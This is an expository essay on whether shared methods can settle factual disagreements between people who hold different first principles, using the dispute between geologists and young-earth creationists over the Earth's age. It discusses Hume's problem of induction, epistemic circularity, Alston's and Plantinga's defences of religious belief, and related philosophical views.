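# Can shared methods settle factual disagreements between people who hold different first principles?

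## What is a disagreement over first principles, and what would count as resolving it?

A first principle is a belief or rule of reasoning that a person uses to judge other beliefs and does not derive from anything more fundamental. People with different first principles can examine the same rock, or read the same book, and reach opposite conclusions about what happened, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. Philosophers have long argued over whether reasoning can resolve such disputes, which belong to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Much of the current debate goes back to 1985, when Robert Fogelin argued that "deep disagreements", which come from a clash of underlying principles, cannot be resolved rationally.

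### The age of the Earth

The standard example is a dispute between a geologist and a young-earth creationist over the age of the Earth. The geologist says it is about 4.54 billion years old. The creationist, who reads the Bible as literal history, says it is about 6,000 years old, the figure that the textual study *Experiential Thinking in Creationism* gives for this view.

Suppose someone asks the geologist why. The geologist would start with radiometric dating. Certain radioactive isotopes (unstable forms of an element) decay into stable ones at a steady rate, with half-lives from 700 million to more than 100 billion years. In the simplest case, a rock starts with none of the decay product and gains or loses parent and product atoms only through decay. Its age is then t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P), where P is the number of parent atoms left, D is the number of product atoms and λ is the decay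 constant.

The Earth's age has to be measured indirectly, because plate tectonics has destroyed its first rocks. *Age of the Earth*, from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), describes how geologists treat the Earth and the meteorites as parts of one system that formed together. Uranium-235 decays to lead-207 and uranium-238 to lead-206, at different rates, so the ratio of the two kinds of lead changes over time. Uranium-free minerals in iron meteorites preserve the original ratio, and the Earth's oldest lead ores preserve a later one. Geologists calculate that the change from one ratio to the other took 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty of less than 1 percent.

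Geologists trust radiometric dating because independent ways of applying it give matching results. In *Age of meteorites and the earth* (1956), the geochemist Clair Patterson found a single age for meteorites by three independent radiometric methods. USGS counts more than 70 dated meteorites, with results that put their formation between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years ago. But geologists cannot use geology to justify treating matching measurements as evidence about a time that nobody witnessed. For that they need a more general principle, something like the claim that observation, together with inference from what people can observe to what they cannot, is a good guide to the past.

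Creationists have a shorter chain of reasons. They get an age of 6,000 years for the earth by reading Genesis and the biblical genealogies as a chronicle, and they trust these texts on the date because they believe God inspired the Bible. The Creation Research Society required its members to accept a statement of faith, quoted in the essay *Creationism*, which says of the Bible that "all of its assertions are historically and scientifically true". Some creationists would defend that claim with further reasons, while others treat it as a starting point for reasoning.

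Each person has defended a factual claim by appealing to a method, and the method by appealing to a principle about methods. An epistemic principle is a first principle about which methods or sources deserve trust on which subjects. The geologist's trust in radiometric dating is not quite a first principle, because it derives from a wider trust in observation and inference. The creationist shares most of that wider trust. Both trust a thermometer, for example, but they disagree about which source to trust when scripture conflicts with observation and inference.

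Guido Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, describes three changes to the case, each of which would let the creationist and the geologist resolve their dispute. The creationist could accept one geological method that can override the Bible, the geologist could accept one biblical passage that can override the scientific evidence, or both could agree to believe a third person who is a religious leader and a trained geologist. Melchior's intuition is that none of these altered disputes was deep to begin with.

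### Where the reasons run out

This pattern extends beyond geology and religion. Anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason. The series of reasons then goes on forever, returns to one the person has already used, or stops at a claim the person doesn't support. This is the regress problem, and the three possible outcomes are known as Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic.

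The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* presents the main modern theories of justification as replies to the regress problem. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons and hold that it is less troublesome than it looks. *The Regress Problem* examines this position by comparing chains of reasons with chains of causes. Coherentists say that beliefs can support one another as a network, so circular support is acceptable if the circle is large enough. Foundationalists hold that the chain can stop because some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs. The same encyclopedia's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an argument for this view based on how inferential justification is defined. If a belief has inferential justification when its holder can infer it from another *justified* belief, the definition relies on the notion it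 was meant to explain, unless there is a different kind of justification to start from.

A basic belief is one that a person does not hold on the basis of other beliefs, such as "I have a headache." Basic beliefs and first principles overlap but differ, because the headache belief is not a standard for judging other beliefs, and a first principle can be a rule that a person follows without ever having put it into words. A basic belief is *properly* basic if the person is rational to hold it without basing it on other beliefs.

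One form of the circular option, which William Alston called epistemic circularity, matters a good deal for disputes about method. It consists of relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out Alston's example. To show that sense perception is reliable, someone might collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs, check how many are true, and generalise from the success rate. But the checking also relies on perception. The argument is not circular in the textbook sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but a person who doubted perception would doubt every premise. Alston thought that memory, introspection and reasoning were in the same position, since none of them can be shown to be reliable without using it at some point. If he is right, the geologist's deepest principle has this weakness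 too, and the fact that the creationist defends scripture by scripture does not, on its own, distinguish the two positions.

### Facts, values and words

A factual disagreement is about what is the case, such as how old the Earth is. Disagreements about what is good, or what someone should do, are different, since a couple may agree on every fact about their lives and still disagree about whether to marry.

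Real disputes often mix factual and moral questions. Fogelin's examples were abortion and affirmative action, yet he traced the abortion dispute to whether immortal souls enter newly fertilised eggs, which is a question about what exists. Evidence and method bear directly on factual questions like this one. Whether they bear on the moral questions is a matter for moral philosophy.

Other disputes are only about words. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that the meaning of an idea consists entirely in the practical effects we conceive its object to have. He concluded that Catholics and Protestants are foolish to think they disagree about what the bread and wine of communion are if they agree about all their sensible effects, "here and hereafter". This test is useful but not neutral, since a Catholic can reject Peirce's theory of meaning. It also gives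 an odd result for a creationist who holds that God made the rocks 6,000 years ago with their present lead ratios already in place. That person would expect every measurement to come out as the geologist expects, so on Peirce's test it is hard to see what the two still disagree about, though both would insist that they do.

*Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* (2025) raises the related worry that people with too little shared background may not be disagreeing at all, only thinking in separate systems. The geologist and the creationist do seem to disagree, because they mean the same thing by "Earth" and "year", and their figures for the Earth's age cannot both be right.

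### Three things "resolved" can mean

Two people can resolve a disagreement by accepting the same answer or by both suspending judgment. Richard Feldman (2005) uses the second possibility to argue against Fogelin in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. In his example, two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955. One finds support in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other finds an equally good source that gives the opposite answer. Feldman argues that both should suspend judgment until they learn more. This would resolve their disagreement, because they would no longer hold different attitudes, but it would not settle who won.

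They might also agree only about what follows from each set of assumptions. If decay rates have never changed and the other assumptions of the method hold, the lead ratios give an age of 4.54 billion years. If the biblical genealogies are a complete and literal record, they give an age of a few thousand years. The geologist and the creationist can accept both statements. This helps them find the source of their disagreement, but they still disagree about the age of the Earth. They would reach a *rational resolution* only if they ended the disagreement in a way that the arguments and evidence warrant, either by agreeing on an answer or by both suspending judgment.

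Feldman holds that a disagreement can be rationally resolved when some way of presenting the arguments and evidence would warrant resolution, meaning that resolution would be the rational response, whatever the people actually do. He rejects the test of whether some presentation would actually bring the two people together. Stubborn people would fail that test despite plain evidence, and people who give in too easily would pass it by conceding points they should have kept.

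For Melchior, by contrast, the interesting kind of irresolvable disagreement is one in which each person reasons faithfully by their own standards, but no method is available that both *believe* to be proper. By that measure, two believers in crystal balls can resolve a dispute by consulting one. He looks at the parties' own standards because, if both were perfectly rational and no proper method existed, they would both suspend judgment and the disagreement would be over.

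These two measures can give different verdicts on the same dispute. If the total evidence supports an age of 4.54 billion years for the Earth, Feldman's account implies that the dispute has a rational resolution, which the creationist is failing to accept. On Melchior's account, the disagreement is irresolvable as long as the two sides share no method. A fair amount of the argument between optimists and pessimists comes from confusing these two claims.

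### How strong is "cannot"?

People who call a dispute irresolvable may mean any of the following:

- No argument or evidence, now or ever, could rationally settle it.
- No argument or evidence now available settles it, though some might later. Melchior's example is a decisive experiment that nobody can perform yet.
- The people involved will not in fact change their minds, whatever anyone shows them.

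A long record of fruitless quarrels is good evidence that people will not change their minds, but almost no evidence that reasons could never settle their disagreement. Showing that reasons could never settle it requires an argument about justification itself, which is why the regress problem keeps coming up in this debate. People can also easily mistake a gap in present methods for a permanent one. Peirce pointed out that a few years before he wrote, hardly anyone would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. Similarly, scientists had no reliable way to measure the age of the Earth before the discovery of radioactivity.

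Whether a disagreement counts as resolvable depends partly on whether we hold people's current standards fixed. Melchior imagines two people from different cultures, one of whom would come to share the other's standards after living and learning in the other's society. Their disagreement would then disappear, but he still counts it as irresolvable because he asks what can be done given the standards they hold now. Someone who thinks people can revise their standards for good reasons will find that stipulation too generous to the pessimist.

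### Calculation, convergence and the old maxim

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the most confident optimist, planned a symbolic language he called the universal characteristic. As Louis Couturat describes it in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), simple ideas get simple signs, complex ideas get combinations of signs that show their parts, and people reason by manipulating the signs under fixed rules, as in algebra. Leibniz blamed the endless disputes of the universities mainly on the vagueness of ordinary language. He expected the new notation to make a fallacy as obvious as a grammatical mistake, and two philosophers who disagreed would say "Let us calculate!" and pick up their pens.

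The scheme could do a great deal to settle disputes that come from confusion, but it does less for the geologist and the creationist, whose dispute has a different source. Couturat explains that every deduction is relative to its premises. The consequences follow necessarily once people assume the premises, but calculation does not force anyone to accept them. Calculation alone also cannot give the age of the Earth. That takes measurements, and the geologist and the creationist disagree about whether to trust those over scripture.

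Peirce thought that investigators would eventually agree on any question with a clear meaning, if they pushed inquiry far enough. His example was the speed of light, which scientists can measure from the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or with laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but converge as each scientist improves the method. He even defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He conceded that human perversity might delay agreement for as long as the species lasts, but denied that any meaningful question is permanently closed to inquiry.

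Patterson's three methods are a small instance of the convergence Peirce had in mind. But everyone in Peirce's example is already measuring things. Peirce promises convergence to "all who investigate", and by investigation he means the method of experience, which he contrasts with reliance on authority. A creationist who ranks scripture above measurement is not investigating in Peirce's sense, and agreement among investigators gives the creationist no reason to start unless he or she already takes convergence as a sign of truth.

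Medieval and early modern writers had a maxim about disagreements over first principles: *contra principia negantem non est disputandum*, "against one who denies the principles, there can be no debate". John Duns Scotus used a version of it around 1300, and the English jurist Edward Coke cited it when explaining that a legal maxim is a proposition everyone grants without proof. The reasoning is that two people need a shared standard to judge an argument, and without one, neither can give the other a reason.

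The maxim is often sound advice about when to stop talking. But to conclude from it that no reasons could ever settle the matter, one must also assume that the two people share no relevant principle and that nobody can argue about principles themselves. The first assumption is doubtful in the case of the Earth, where both sides use their eyes and do arithmetic. Karl Popper attacked the second as the "myth of the framework".

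The maxim also leaves open who decides what counts as a principle. King James VI of Scotland invoked it in his *Daemonologie* (1597) against a doubter who denied that witches existed. He then immediately offered proof from scripture, daily experience and confessions.

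## Does science rest on assumptions it cannot prove, and does that make all starting points equal?

The geologist's chain of reasons ended in the principle that observation and inference are a good guide to the past. The creationist can fairly ask the geologist to prove that principle. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him. Hume's argument is very strong, but it does not support the further claim, made by some defenders of religious belief, that if scientists also start from something unproved, they have no business criticising anyone else's starting point.

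### Hume's argument

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include arithmetic and geometry. We can establish by thought alone that three times five is half of thirty, and denying it is a contradiction. Matters of fact concern what exists or happens, and we can deny them without contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" makes sense, however sure we are that it is false.

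Hume argued that people learn matters of fact they have neither observed nor remembered by reasoning from causes to effects, or from effects to causes. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has received a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Hume also argued that people learn what causes what only from experience. Even Adam, with perfect powers of reason, could not have inferred from the look of water that it would suffocate him.

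So everything depends on what supports a conclusion from experience. Hume's example is bread. "The bread I ate before nourished me" and "the next loaf that looks like it will nourish me" are different claims, and getting from one to the other takes a step. Philosophers call this kind of step, from observed cases to unobserved ones, induction. It seems to need a principle, roughly that the future will resemble the past. Hume held that there are only two kinds of reasoning that might establish this principle:

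1. **Demonstration**, or proof by thought alone, can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But there is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and burns like fire. So no demonstration can rule such a change out.
2. **Reasoning from experience** already relies on the principle. Someone who argues that the future has always resembled the past, and therefore will go on doing so, has assumed the point in question.

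This is the same epistemic circularity that Alston found in attempts to show that perception is reliable.

Popular accounts sometimes give a weaker version of the first step. Patrick Brissey, in *Hume's Problem of Induction* (2024), explains that nobody can prove a universal principle because nobody can observe all of its instances. That is true, but the problem also applies to more modest claims. Leah Henderson points out in *The Problem of Induction* that philosophers can state the argument without any universal principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the very next piece of bread will fail to nourish.

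The problem also applies to inferences about the past. Physicists have measured radioactive decay for little more than a century, but geologists apply their results to 4.54 billion years of Earth's history. It is logically possible that uranium once decayed at a different rate.

Hume was quite satisfied with induction in practical life, and said that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. But he wanted to know what inductive inference rests on, and his answer was habit. A child who has burned a hand on a candle avoids flames from then on, and nobody thinks the child has worked through a subtle argument first. Scholars disagree about whether Hume concluded that induction is unjustified or only that reasoning is not what leads us to it. Bertrand Russell, who took the sceptical reading seriously, wrote that "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity"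 if the problem has no solution.

### Why probability does not solve the problem

The mathematics of probability cannot show on its own that the next loaf of bread is likely to nourish us, let alone prove that it will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, explains why with an example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and then asks how likely the next ball is to be red.

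That depends on the person's *prior*, the probability they gave each possibility before seeing the evidence. Suppose Ann thinks that the maker of the urn picked a number at random between 0 and 1, and that every ball has that fixed chance of being red. To make her prediction, she averages over all the possible values of that chance, θ, giving more weight to values that fit the draws better. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this gives

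∫θ⁴(1−θ)⁶dθ ÷ ∫θ³(1−θ)⁶dθ = 4/11.

It is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that the next ball is red, after r red balls in n draws, as (r + 1)/(n + 2).

Ben thinks the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, and nobody is putting balls back. Nine draws have left seven red balls among eleven, so his answer is 7/11.

Before the first draw, Ann and Ben both put the chance of red at one half. After they saw the same nine balls and did the arithmetic correctly, Ann lowered her estimate to 36 percent and Ben raised his to 64 percent. They disagreed because Ann takes each white ball as a sign that more white balls will follow, while Ben reasons that each one leaves fewer white balls to draw.

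The calculation turns a prior and some evidence into a prediction, but it does not supply the prior, which now contains the assumption that Hume identified. Laplace tried to supply the prior with the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. But people can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Suppose all you know about a cube is that its sides are less than 2 centimetres long. If you spread your probability evenly over lengths, the chance that the sides are under 1 centimetre is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over volumes, the chance is 1/8. Henderson notes that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior that reason alone could determine.

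Some priors are much stranger than Ben's. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is certain that each sunrise depends on drawing a slip marked "Yes" from a barrel with a limited supply. For this person, every sunrise makes the next one less likely. He then generalises to reasoners who expect something less the more often it has happened. Their predictions keep failing, but they defend their way of reasoning by saying it has never worked before, which by their own logic is a reason to expect it to work next time.

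The philosopher Wesley Salmon turned the same idea into a formal rule, which John Norton discusses in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. If most of the As examined so far have not been B, the rule is to expect the next A to be B. The rule passes when tested on its own record, because most of its past uses have failed and so, by the rule, the next one should succeed. Ordinary induction passes its own test too, because it has mostly worked and so should go on working. Salmon also described a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees that it is. Since all three methods pass their own tests, passing can't be what makes a method trustworthy.

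### Norton: facts instead of a universal rule

Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks Hume's problem depends on a mistake about how induction works. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but finding that a few samples of wax melt at 91°C doesn't justify the same conclusion about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, so we can't use a rule about form to distinguish the good one from the bad one.

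Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, argues that a few samples can support a conclusion about all bismuth but not about all wax, because samples of a chemical element generally agree in their physical properties and no such fact holds for waxes. Some elements come in several forms with different properties, so a chemist who generalizes about bismuth takes the risk that it is one of them. On this view, every induction depends on some local fact like this and not on a universal rule, so there is no such rule for Hume to ask us to prove.

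One can still ask what supports the fact about elements. Norton answers that chemists have worked out which substances are elements, and physicists have found that an element consists of atoms of one type, mostly arranged in the same way. Each answer raises another question, and following them all would eventually lead through most of science. Norton regards this as harmless because there is ordinary evidence at every step.

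John Worrall and Thomas Kelly objected that the process could never have begun. Kelly argues that just before we gained our first piece of inductive knowledge, we knew only particular things we had observed and lacked the more general fact we needed to go beyond them.

Norton replies by comparing science to building an arch. An unsupported arch would fall before masons placed the keystone, so they hold the stones up with scaffolding until the arch supports itself. Scientists can similarly adopt a general claim as a hypothesis, use it to draw inferences, and later find evidence for it. The resulting claims support one another in many directions. For example, Newton's law of gravity gives astronomers a reason to fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and the elliptical orbits of the planets are in turn evidence for Newton's law.

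In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Patrick Skeels builds on Kelly to make a different point. If the fact about elements licenses the inference whether or not anyone knows it, then a defender of a universal rule can likewise say that induction is fine as long as nature is in fact uniform, and Hume's problem should never have worried anyone. If the chemist must know the fact, then the chemist needs a justification for believing it, and the regress returns. In his later book, Norton says that his theory concerns which propositions support which others, and that what people know or believe is a separate matter. That position is consistent, but the creationist asked for a reason to *believe* the geologist's facts, and a theory of support between propositions does not provide one from outside the system.

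Norton is more convincing on how scientists defend their conclusions in practice. Geologists support their figure for the age of the Earth with the physics of nuclei, the chemistry of lead and the composition of meteorites, not with a general claim that nature is uniform. Anyone who rejects that figure has to reject a good deal else. Norton remarks that scepticism about evolution eventually requires doubts about geology, radiochemistry and cosmology too.

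He also accepts that a scientific and a religious picture of the world may each have its own facts, and therefore its own inductions. Where they disagree, he says, at most one is correct, and if people actively pursue both, the two will eventually address the same questions and one will typically prevail. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about how inquiry will go, and Hume would ask what justifies it.

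### Maxwell: state the assumption openly

Nicholas Maxwell, by contrast, thinks that physics depends on a very general assumption about the universe, and that physicists should admit it.

Maxwell (2007), in *The Problem of Induction and Metaphysical Assumptions*, describes a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. It makes the same predictions as Newton's theory, except that solid gold spheres, each with a mass of a thousand tons, attract each other by an inverse cube law when they move in otherwise empty space up to a mile apart. Nobody has tested this, so all the evidence for Newton's theory fits the rival equally well. There are infinitely many theories like it. Some fit the evidence *better* than the accepted theory, because one can replace each of the accepted theory's known failed predictions with the result that experimenters observed.

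Physicists never consider patchwork theories, which have different laws for different phenomena. Maxwell concludes that physicists are in effect assuming that no such theory is true. He says there is "no hope whatsoever" of an argument that this assumption is true, but he still wants physicists to state it, because an explicit assumption is easier to criticise and improve. Specific versions of the assumption have often been wrong. Seventeenth-century physicists thought that everything consisted of corpuscles that interact only by contact. Their successors replaced this with point-particles surrounded by fields of force, and later with a single unified field.

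Maxwell arranges the assumptions in a hierarchy to organise the criticism of them. The top assumption is only that we can gain some knowledge of our local circumstances. If that is false, no method will help us, so we lose nothing by accepting it. The assumptions below it are that the universe is comprehensible in some way, that a single unified physical theory describes it, and that it consists of some particular kind of thing. The assumptions become riskier further down, and scientists should be most willing to revise the riskiest ones.

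Bas van Fraassen had already called attempts to support science with principles like these a "mug's game". The principles justify the theories, and then the success of the theories justifies the principles. Maxwell takes the objection seriously and strengthens it with an example. Suppose someone believes that gravity will become a repulsive force in 2150. Every success of ordinary physics so far is also a success for this person's physics, so it equally supports the view that the laws of nature will change in 2150.

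He responds by adding another assumption near the top of the hierarchy, that the universe will not turn out to be misleading in a way nobody could have discovered beforehand. He argues that we should accept this assumption because we have much to gain and little to lose. If the laws of nature are going to change without warning, we cannot prepare for it.

This advice gives us a good reason to act on the assumption, but, as Maxwell says, it gives no reason to think the assumption is true. Gerhard Schurz answers Hume differently, by comparing methods of prediction by their past success. His answer belongs with the question of what track records can decide.

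### The parity argument

Maxwell's candour suits anyone who wants to say that scientists and believers are in the same boat. The parity argument is the argument that science has unproved assumptions too, so other unproved starting points are no worse. Written out for the dispute about the Earth, it goes roughly like this:

1. Science depends on at least one assumption that nobody can prove without circularity.
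2. Anyone who relies on an assumption that they cannot prove holds it by faith.
3. No assumption that people hold by faith is more reasonable than any other.
4. So it is as reasonable to trust scripture over measurement as to trust measurement over scripture.

The geologist should accept premise 1. Norton would say that science rests on many local assumptions and no single grand one, but neither he nor Maxwell offers a proof that starts from nothing.

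Premise 2 depends on the word "faith", but being unproved, being arbitrary and being held by faith are different things. An assumption is *unproved* if nobody has a non-circular argument that establishes it. It is *arbitrary* if the person had no more reason to choose it than to choose its rivals. A person holds it *by faith*, in the sense critics of religion usually mean, if they are determined to keep it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Many religious people instead use the word to mean trust in someone they have reason to rely on.

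Ben believes, without proof, that the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones. His belief need not be arbitrary, since he may have watched someone fill a similar urn. And if he would give it up after seeing an eleventh red ball, he does not hold it by faith in the critics' sense.

It is harder to show that induction itself isn't arbitrary, because there is no deeper principle to appeal to. Still, no one has a workable alternative, and even people who argue against induction rely on it in everyday life. It also fits with our other beliefs, including those about how animals with brains like ours came to survive. None of this would persuade Hume's sceptic, but it gives people who already reason roughly as we do some grounds for preferring induction to its opposite, so their choice is not arbitrary.

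If "faith" in premise 2 just means trust without proof, the premise is true by definition. But premise 3 then means that all unproved assumptions are equally reasonable, which hardly anyone believes. The assumptions behind crystal gazing would be as reasonable as those behind astronomy, and the creationist would have to give equal standing to the Hindu texts in which one day of the god Brahma lasts 4.32 billion years. If "faith" means a resolve to ignore contrary evidence, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is false. The argument seems to work only if "faith" changes its meaning between the two premises.

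Even if a parity argument succeeded, it would show only that the creationist's starting point is no worse than the geologist's, which is no reason to think that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Yudkowsky also finds it odd that people who say science, too, is based on faith say it as an accusation, since they usually think faith is a good thing.

### Shared assumptions and added ones

A more direct reply, which does not depend on what "faith" means, is that the creationist also relies on perception, memory and induction. Reading Genesis takes eyesight, and adding up the ages in a genealogy takes memory. Anyone who opens a Bible also expects the words to mean what they meant yesterday, which is an induction. Hume's problem therefore affects the creationist just as much as the geologist, and cannot count in favour of either.

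They disagree about an additional belief, the creationist's view that scripture overrides these shared sources about the distant past. The philosopher Robert Adams (1994) similarly places sense perception in the "substructure" of our thought and religion in the superstructure. Children learn to form some beliefs by perception before they learn to talk, but nobody learns to date the Earth from Genesis that early.

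A creationist can reasonably reply that geologists add an assumption of their own, that God never interfered with the rocks. But geologists can treat this as a working assumption, at least partly open to evidence, rather than a first principle. If decay rates had changed by different amounts for different isotopes, methods that use different isotopes would give conflicting ages. This test couldn't detect a God who altered everything in step without leaving a trace, but the same is true of any number of other invisible causes, and the creationist doesn't believe in most of those either.

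People can reasonably add a new source of evidence to the ones they already trust. Telescopes came to be trusted partly because people could check them against the naked eye, for instance by pointing one at a distant ship and waiting for it to come in. Creationists can try to support scripture in the same way, by checking its claims against archaeology or its prophecies against later events. They are then using methods they share with their opponents, and have to accept results that count against scripture.

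### Examining an assumption with the mind that relies on it

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about what people should do when they reach assumptions they can't justify by anything more basic. One person says that such an assumption has no justification, so we must simply accept it and there is nothing left to examine. Another keeps examining it, while admitting that they are doing so with a mind that already relies on it.

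He applies the second attitude to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. He asks how well it has worked in practice, whether the universe looks like the kind of place where it would work, and whether natural selection could have produced brains that use it successfully. Answering these questions is circular in a way, since he uses Occam's razor to do it. But he thinks there is no alternative, because he would still be the one deciding to trust anything he consulted instead.

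Yudkowsky argues that accepting this circular argument does not mean accepting every other one. He gives the example of a sheet of paper with two sentences on it: "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." The sentences support each other, but there is no believable explanation of how the correct mass could have ended up on the paper. He thinks that "the Bible is the word of God, because the Bible says so" has the same fault as it stands. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, its claims about its own origins would deserve consideration. By the same reasoning, any error in the book counts against its claims about itself. Yudkowsky accepts the corresponding risk for induction. If the future stopped resembling the past even at the most basic level, and he somehow survived, he would have to start doubting induction.

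The distinction is useful, but it does not neatly separate science from religion. The Creation Research Society put an assumption beyond examination when it asked its members to affirm in advance that the Bible is scientifically true. Many believers do not do this. Yudkowsky himself observes that people who leave a religion usually do so by examining it from within, when they notice unanswered prayers or find that a doctrine makes no sense on its own terms. Scientists can also be as stubborn about a favourite theory as anyone else.

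Honest examination does not guarantee a good result either. Reasoners who expect patterns to break can examine that principle sincerely, and it will pass every time. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection would have eliminated such creatures and that we are not them, but he relies on induction to know this about natural selection. His approach gives ordinary people a way to correct many of their mistakes, but it cannot help a mind that is wrong at every level.

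### Alston's case for trusting established practices

William Alston made the best argument on the religious side. He used epistemic circularity to argue for equal treatment of "doxastic practices", his term for established ways of forming beliefs, such as sense perception, memory and introspection. None of these has a non-circular defence, yet it would be absurd to stop trusting them all. Alston concluded that it is reasonable to trust an established practice until we find reason to doubt it. *Placing the Burden of Proof*, New Oxford Review's review of his book *Perceiving God*, sums up his principle as "innocent until proven guilty".

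Alston then applied the principle to religious experience. Some Christians believe they are aware of God comforting or strengthening them, and form beliefs about God on that basis. Alston (1992) argues in *The autonomy of religious experience* that these experiences support beliefs about God in much the way that sense perception supports beliefs about physical objects. The practice of forming beliefs this way has a long history, its own concepts, and ways of weeding out delusions. For example, a community may reject someone's reported message from God because it conflicts with what they take God to be like. If we ask for independent proof that the practice is reliable, we are asking for something we cannot provide for eyesight.

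The demand for consistency is fair, and anyone who rejects religious experience *only* because its defence is circular applies a double standard. But initial trust is just the first step in an assessment, and religious experience faces problems soon afterwards.

Alston himself saw religious diversity as the worst problem for his view. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* (1988), he notes that Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists seem to have the same general sort of grounds for their beliefs as Christians do, and asks, "why should I suppose that we are right and they are wrong?" A summary of his book by Internet Infidels, a secularist website, also singles out diversity as the hardest problem. Eyesight doesn't face a comparable problem, since people from different cultures who look at the same table mostly agree that it is a table. Internal checks don't help much, because Christians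 and Hindus each use their own doctrine to sort real experiences of God from false ones, so the checks differ just where the religions do.

Christopher Eberle (1998), in *The Autonomy and Explanation of Mystical Perception*, raises the worry that Alston's defence of mystical perception seems to leave no room for criticising it. Alston did leave some room, because he held that a practice loses its claim to trust if its results keep conflicting with those of practices we hold to more firmly. He gave reading tea leaves as an example.

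That condition counts against the creationist. Alston was defending beliefs such as "God is strengthening me now", which no geologist's instrument could contradict. But reading Genesis as a chronicle gives results, such as a date for the Earth, that conflict with observation and inference, which the creationist relies on every day. By Alston's own standard, this practice deserves some initial trust but then loses it. The creationist could reply that he or she holds to scripture more firmly than to geology. But the conflict is with a much larger body of everyday inference, and it is hard to distrust that inference about rocks while trusting it about bridges and medicines.

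### Does the uniformity of nature presuppose God?

Alston asked for equal treatment, but the Dutch-American theologian Cornelius Van Til (1895–1987) and his student Greg Bahnsen (1948–1995) claimed that only Christians are entitled to use induction. Their position, presuppositionalism, holds that there is no neutral ground from which to argue for God, so Christians should argue that all reasoning presupposes the God of the Bible. Bahnsen defended this position in a well-known 1985 debate with the atheist Gordon Stein.

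Part of Van Til and Bahnsen's argument concerns the uniformity of nature, which scientists expect. They say Hume showed that someone who thinks the universe is ultimately a product of chance has no reason to expect it. Christians do have a reason, they argue, because God governs the world and promised in Genesis that seedtime and harvest would not cease. They conclude that atheists who do science are relying on God while denying him. Van Til compared the unbeliever to a little girl who can slap her father's face only because he is holding her on his lap.

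The Christian answer to Hume must also explain why God will keep the promise tomorrow. Arguing that he always has is an induction. Citing scripture's statement that he does not change relies on scripture, and on the reader's eyes and memory. Van Til accepted that any defence of an ultimate standard is circular, but he thought only the Christian circle made sense of the world. Since he allows circular arguments, he can't object to the geologist's merely because it is circular.

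He would also need to show that only the Christian God could make nature regular, which is a much stronger claim than that the Christian God could. A Muslim can say that Allah sustains the laws of nature, a deist that God set the laws and then left them alone, and an atheist that nature is regular and nobody knows why. The atheist leaves the regularity unexplained, but the Christian, by assuming a God who wills nature to be regular, assumes everything the atheist does and more. And if Norton is right that inductions rest on many local facts, scientists do not depend on a single principle of uniformity that God would have to guarantee.

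The argument is awkward for young-earth creationists in any case. Radiometric dating relies on the kind of regularity that God is supposed to guarantee. To avoid its results, some creationists propose that radioactive decay was once enormously faster than it is now. They would have to explain why God's promise of regularity applies to the harvest but not to radioactive decay.

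## What is a properly basic belief, and why did Plantinga say belief in God could be one?

Alston defended whole practices of forming beliefs, whereas the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga focused on particular beliefs. A belief is properly basic if a person can rationally hold it without inferring it from others, and Plantinga argued that belief in God can meet this standard. He later argued that a critic cannot show that belief in God is unwarranted without first arguing that it is false. If he is right, a believer and an atheist cannot settle which of them is reasonable until they settle whether God exists.

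### The demand for evidence

Plantinga was answering what he called the evidentialist objection, that belief in God is irrational because there is not enough evidence for it. In *Reason and Belief in God* (1983) he gives several versions. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. Bertrand Russell said that if he met God after death, he would say there had not been enough evidence. The philosopher Antony Flew said that believers have the burden of proof.

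Michael Scriven went further and thought that people with no evidence for God ought to believe that there is no God, just as they disbelieve in Santa Claus. Plantinga shows that this rule leads to an absurd result if it covers every claim that something exists. One such claim is that there is at least one human being whom God did not create. If God exists, God created all of us, so any argument for this claim is also an argument against God. If all arguments for and against God fail, Scriven's rule tells us to believe both that God does not exist and that there is no human being whom God did not create, meaning that God created everyone.

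The first premise of the more moderate objection is that belief in God is irrational without sufficient evidence, and the second is that there isn't sufficient evidence. Believers who offer proofs of God's existence usually dispute only the second premise, but Plantinga disputed the first. By "evidence" he meant other beliefs that support the one in question, so he was asking whether belief in God needs any argument to be rational.

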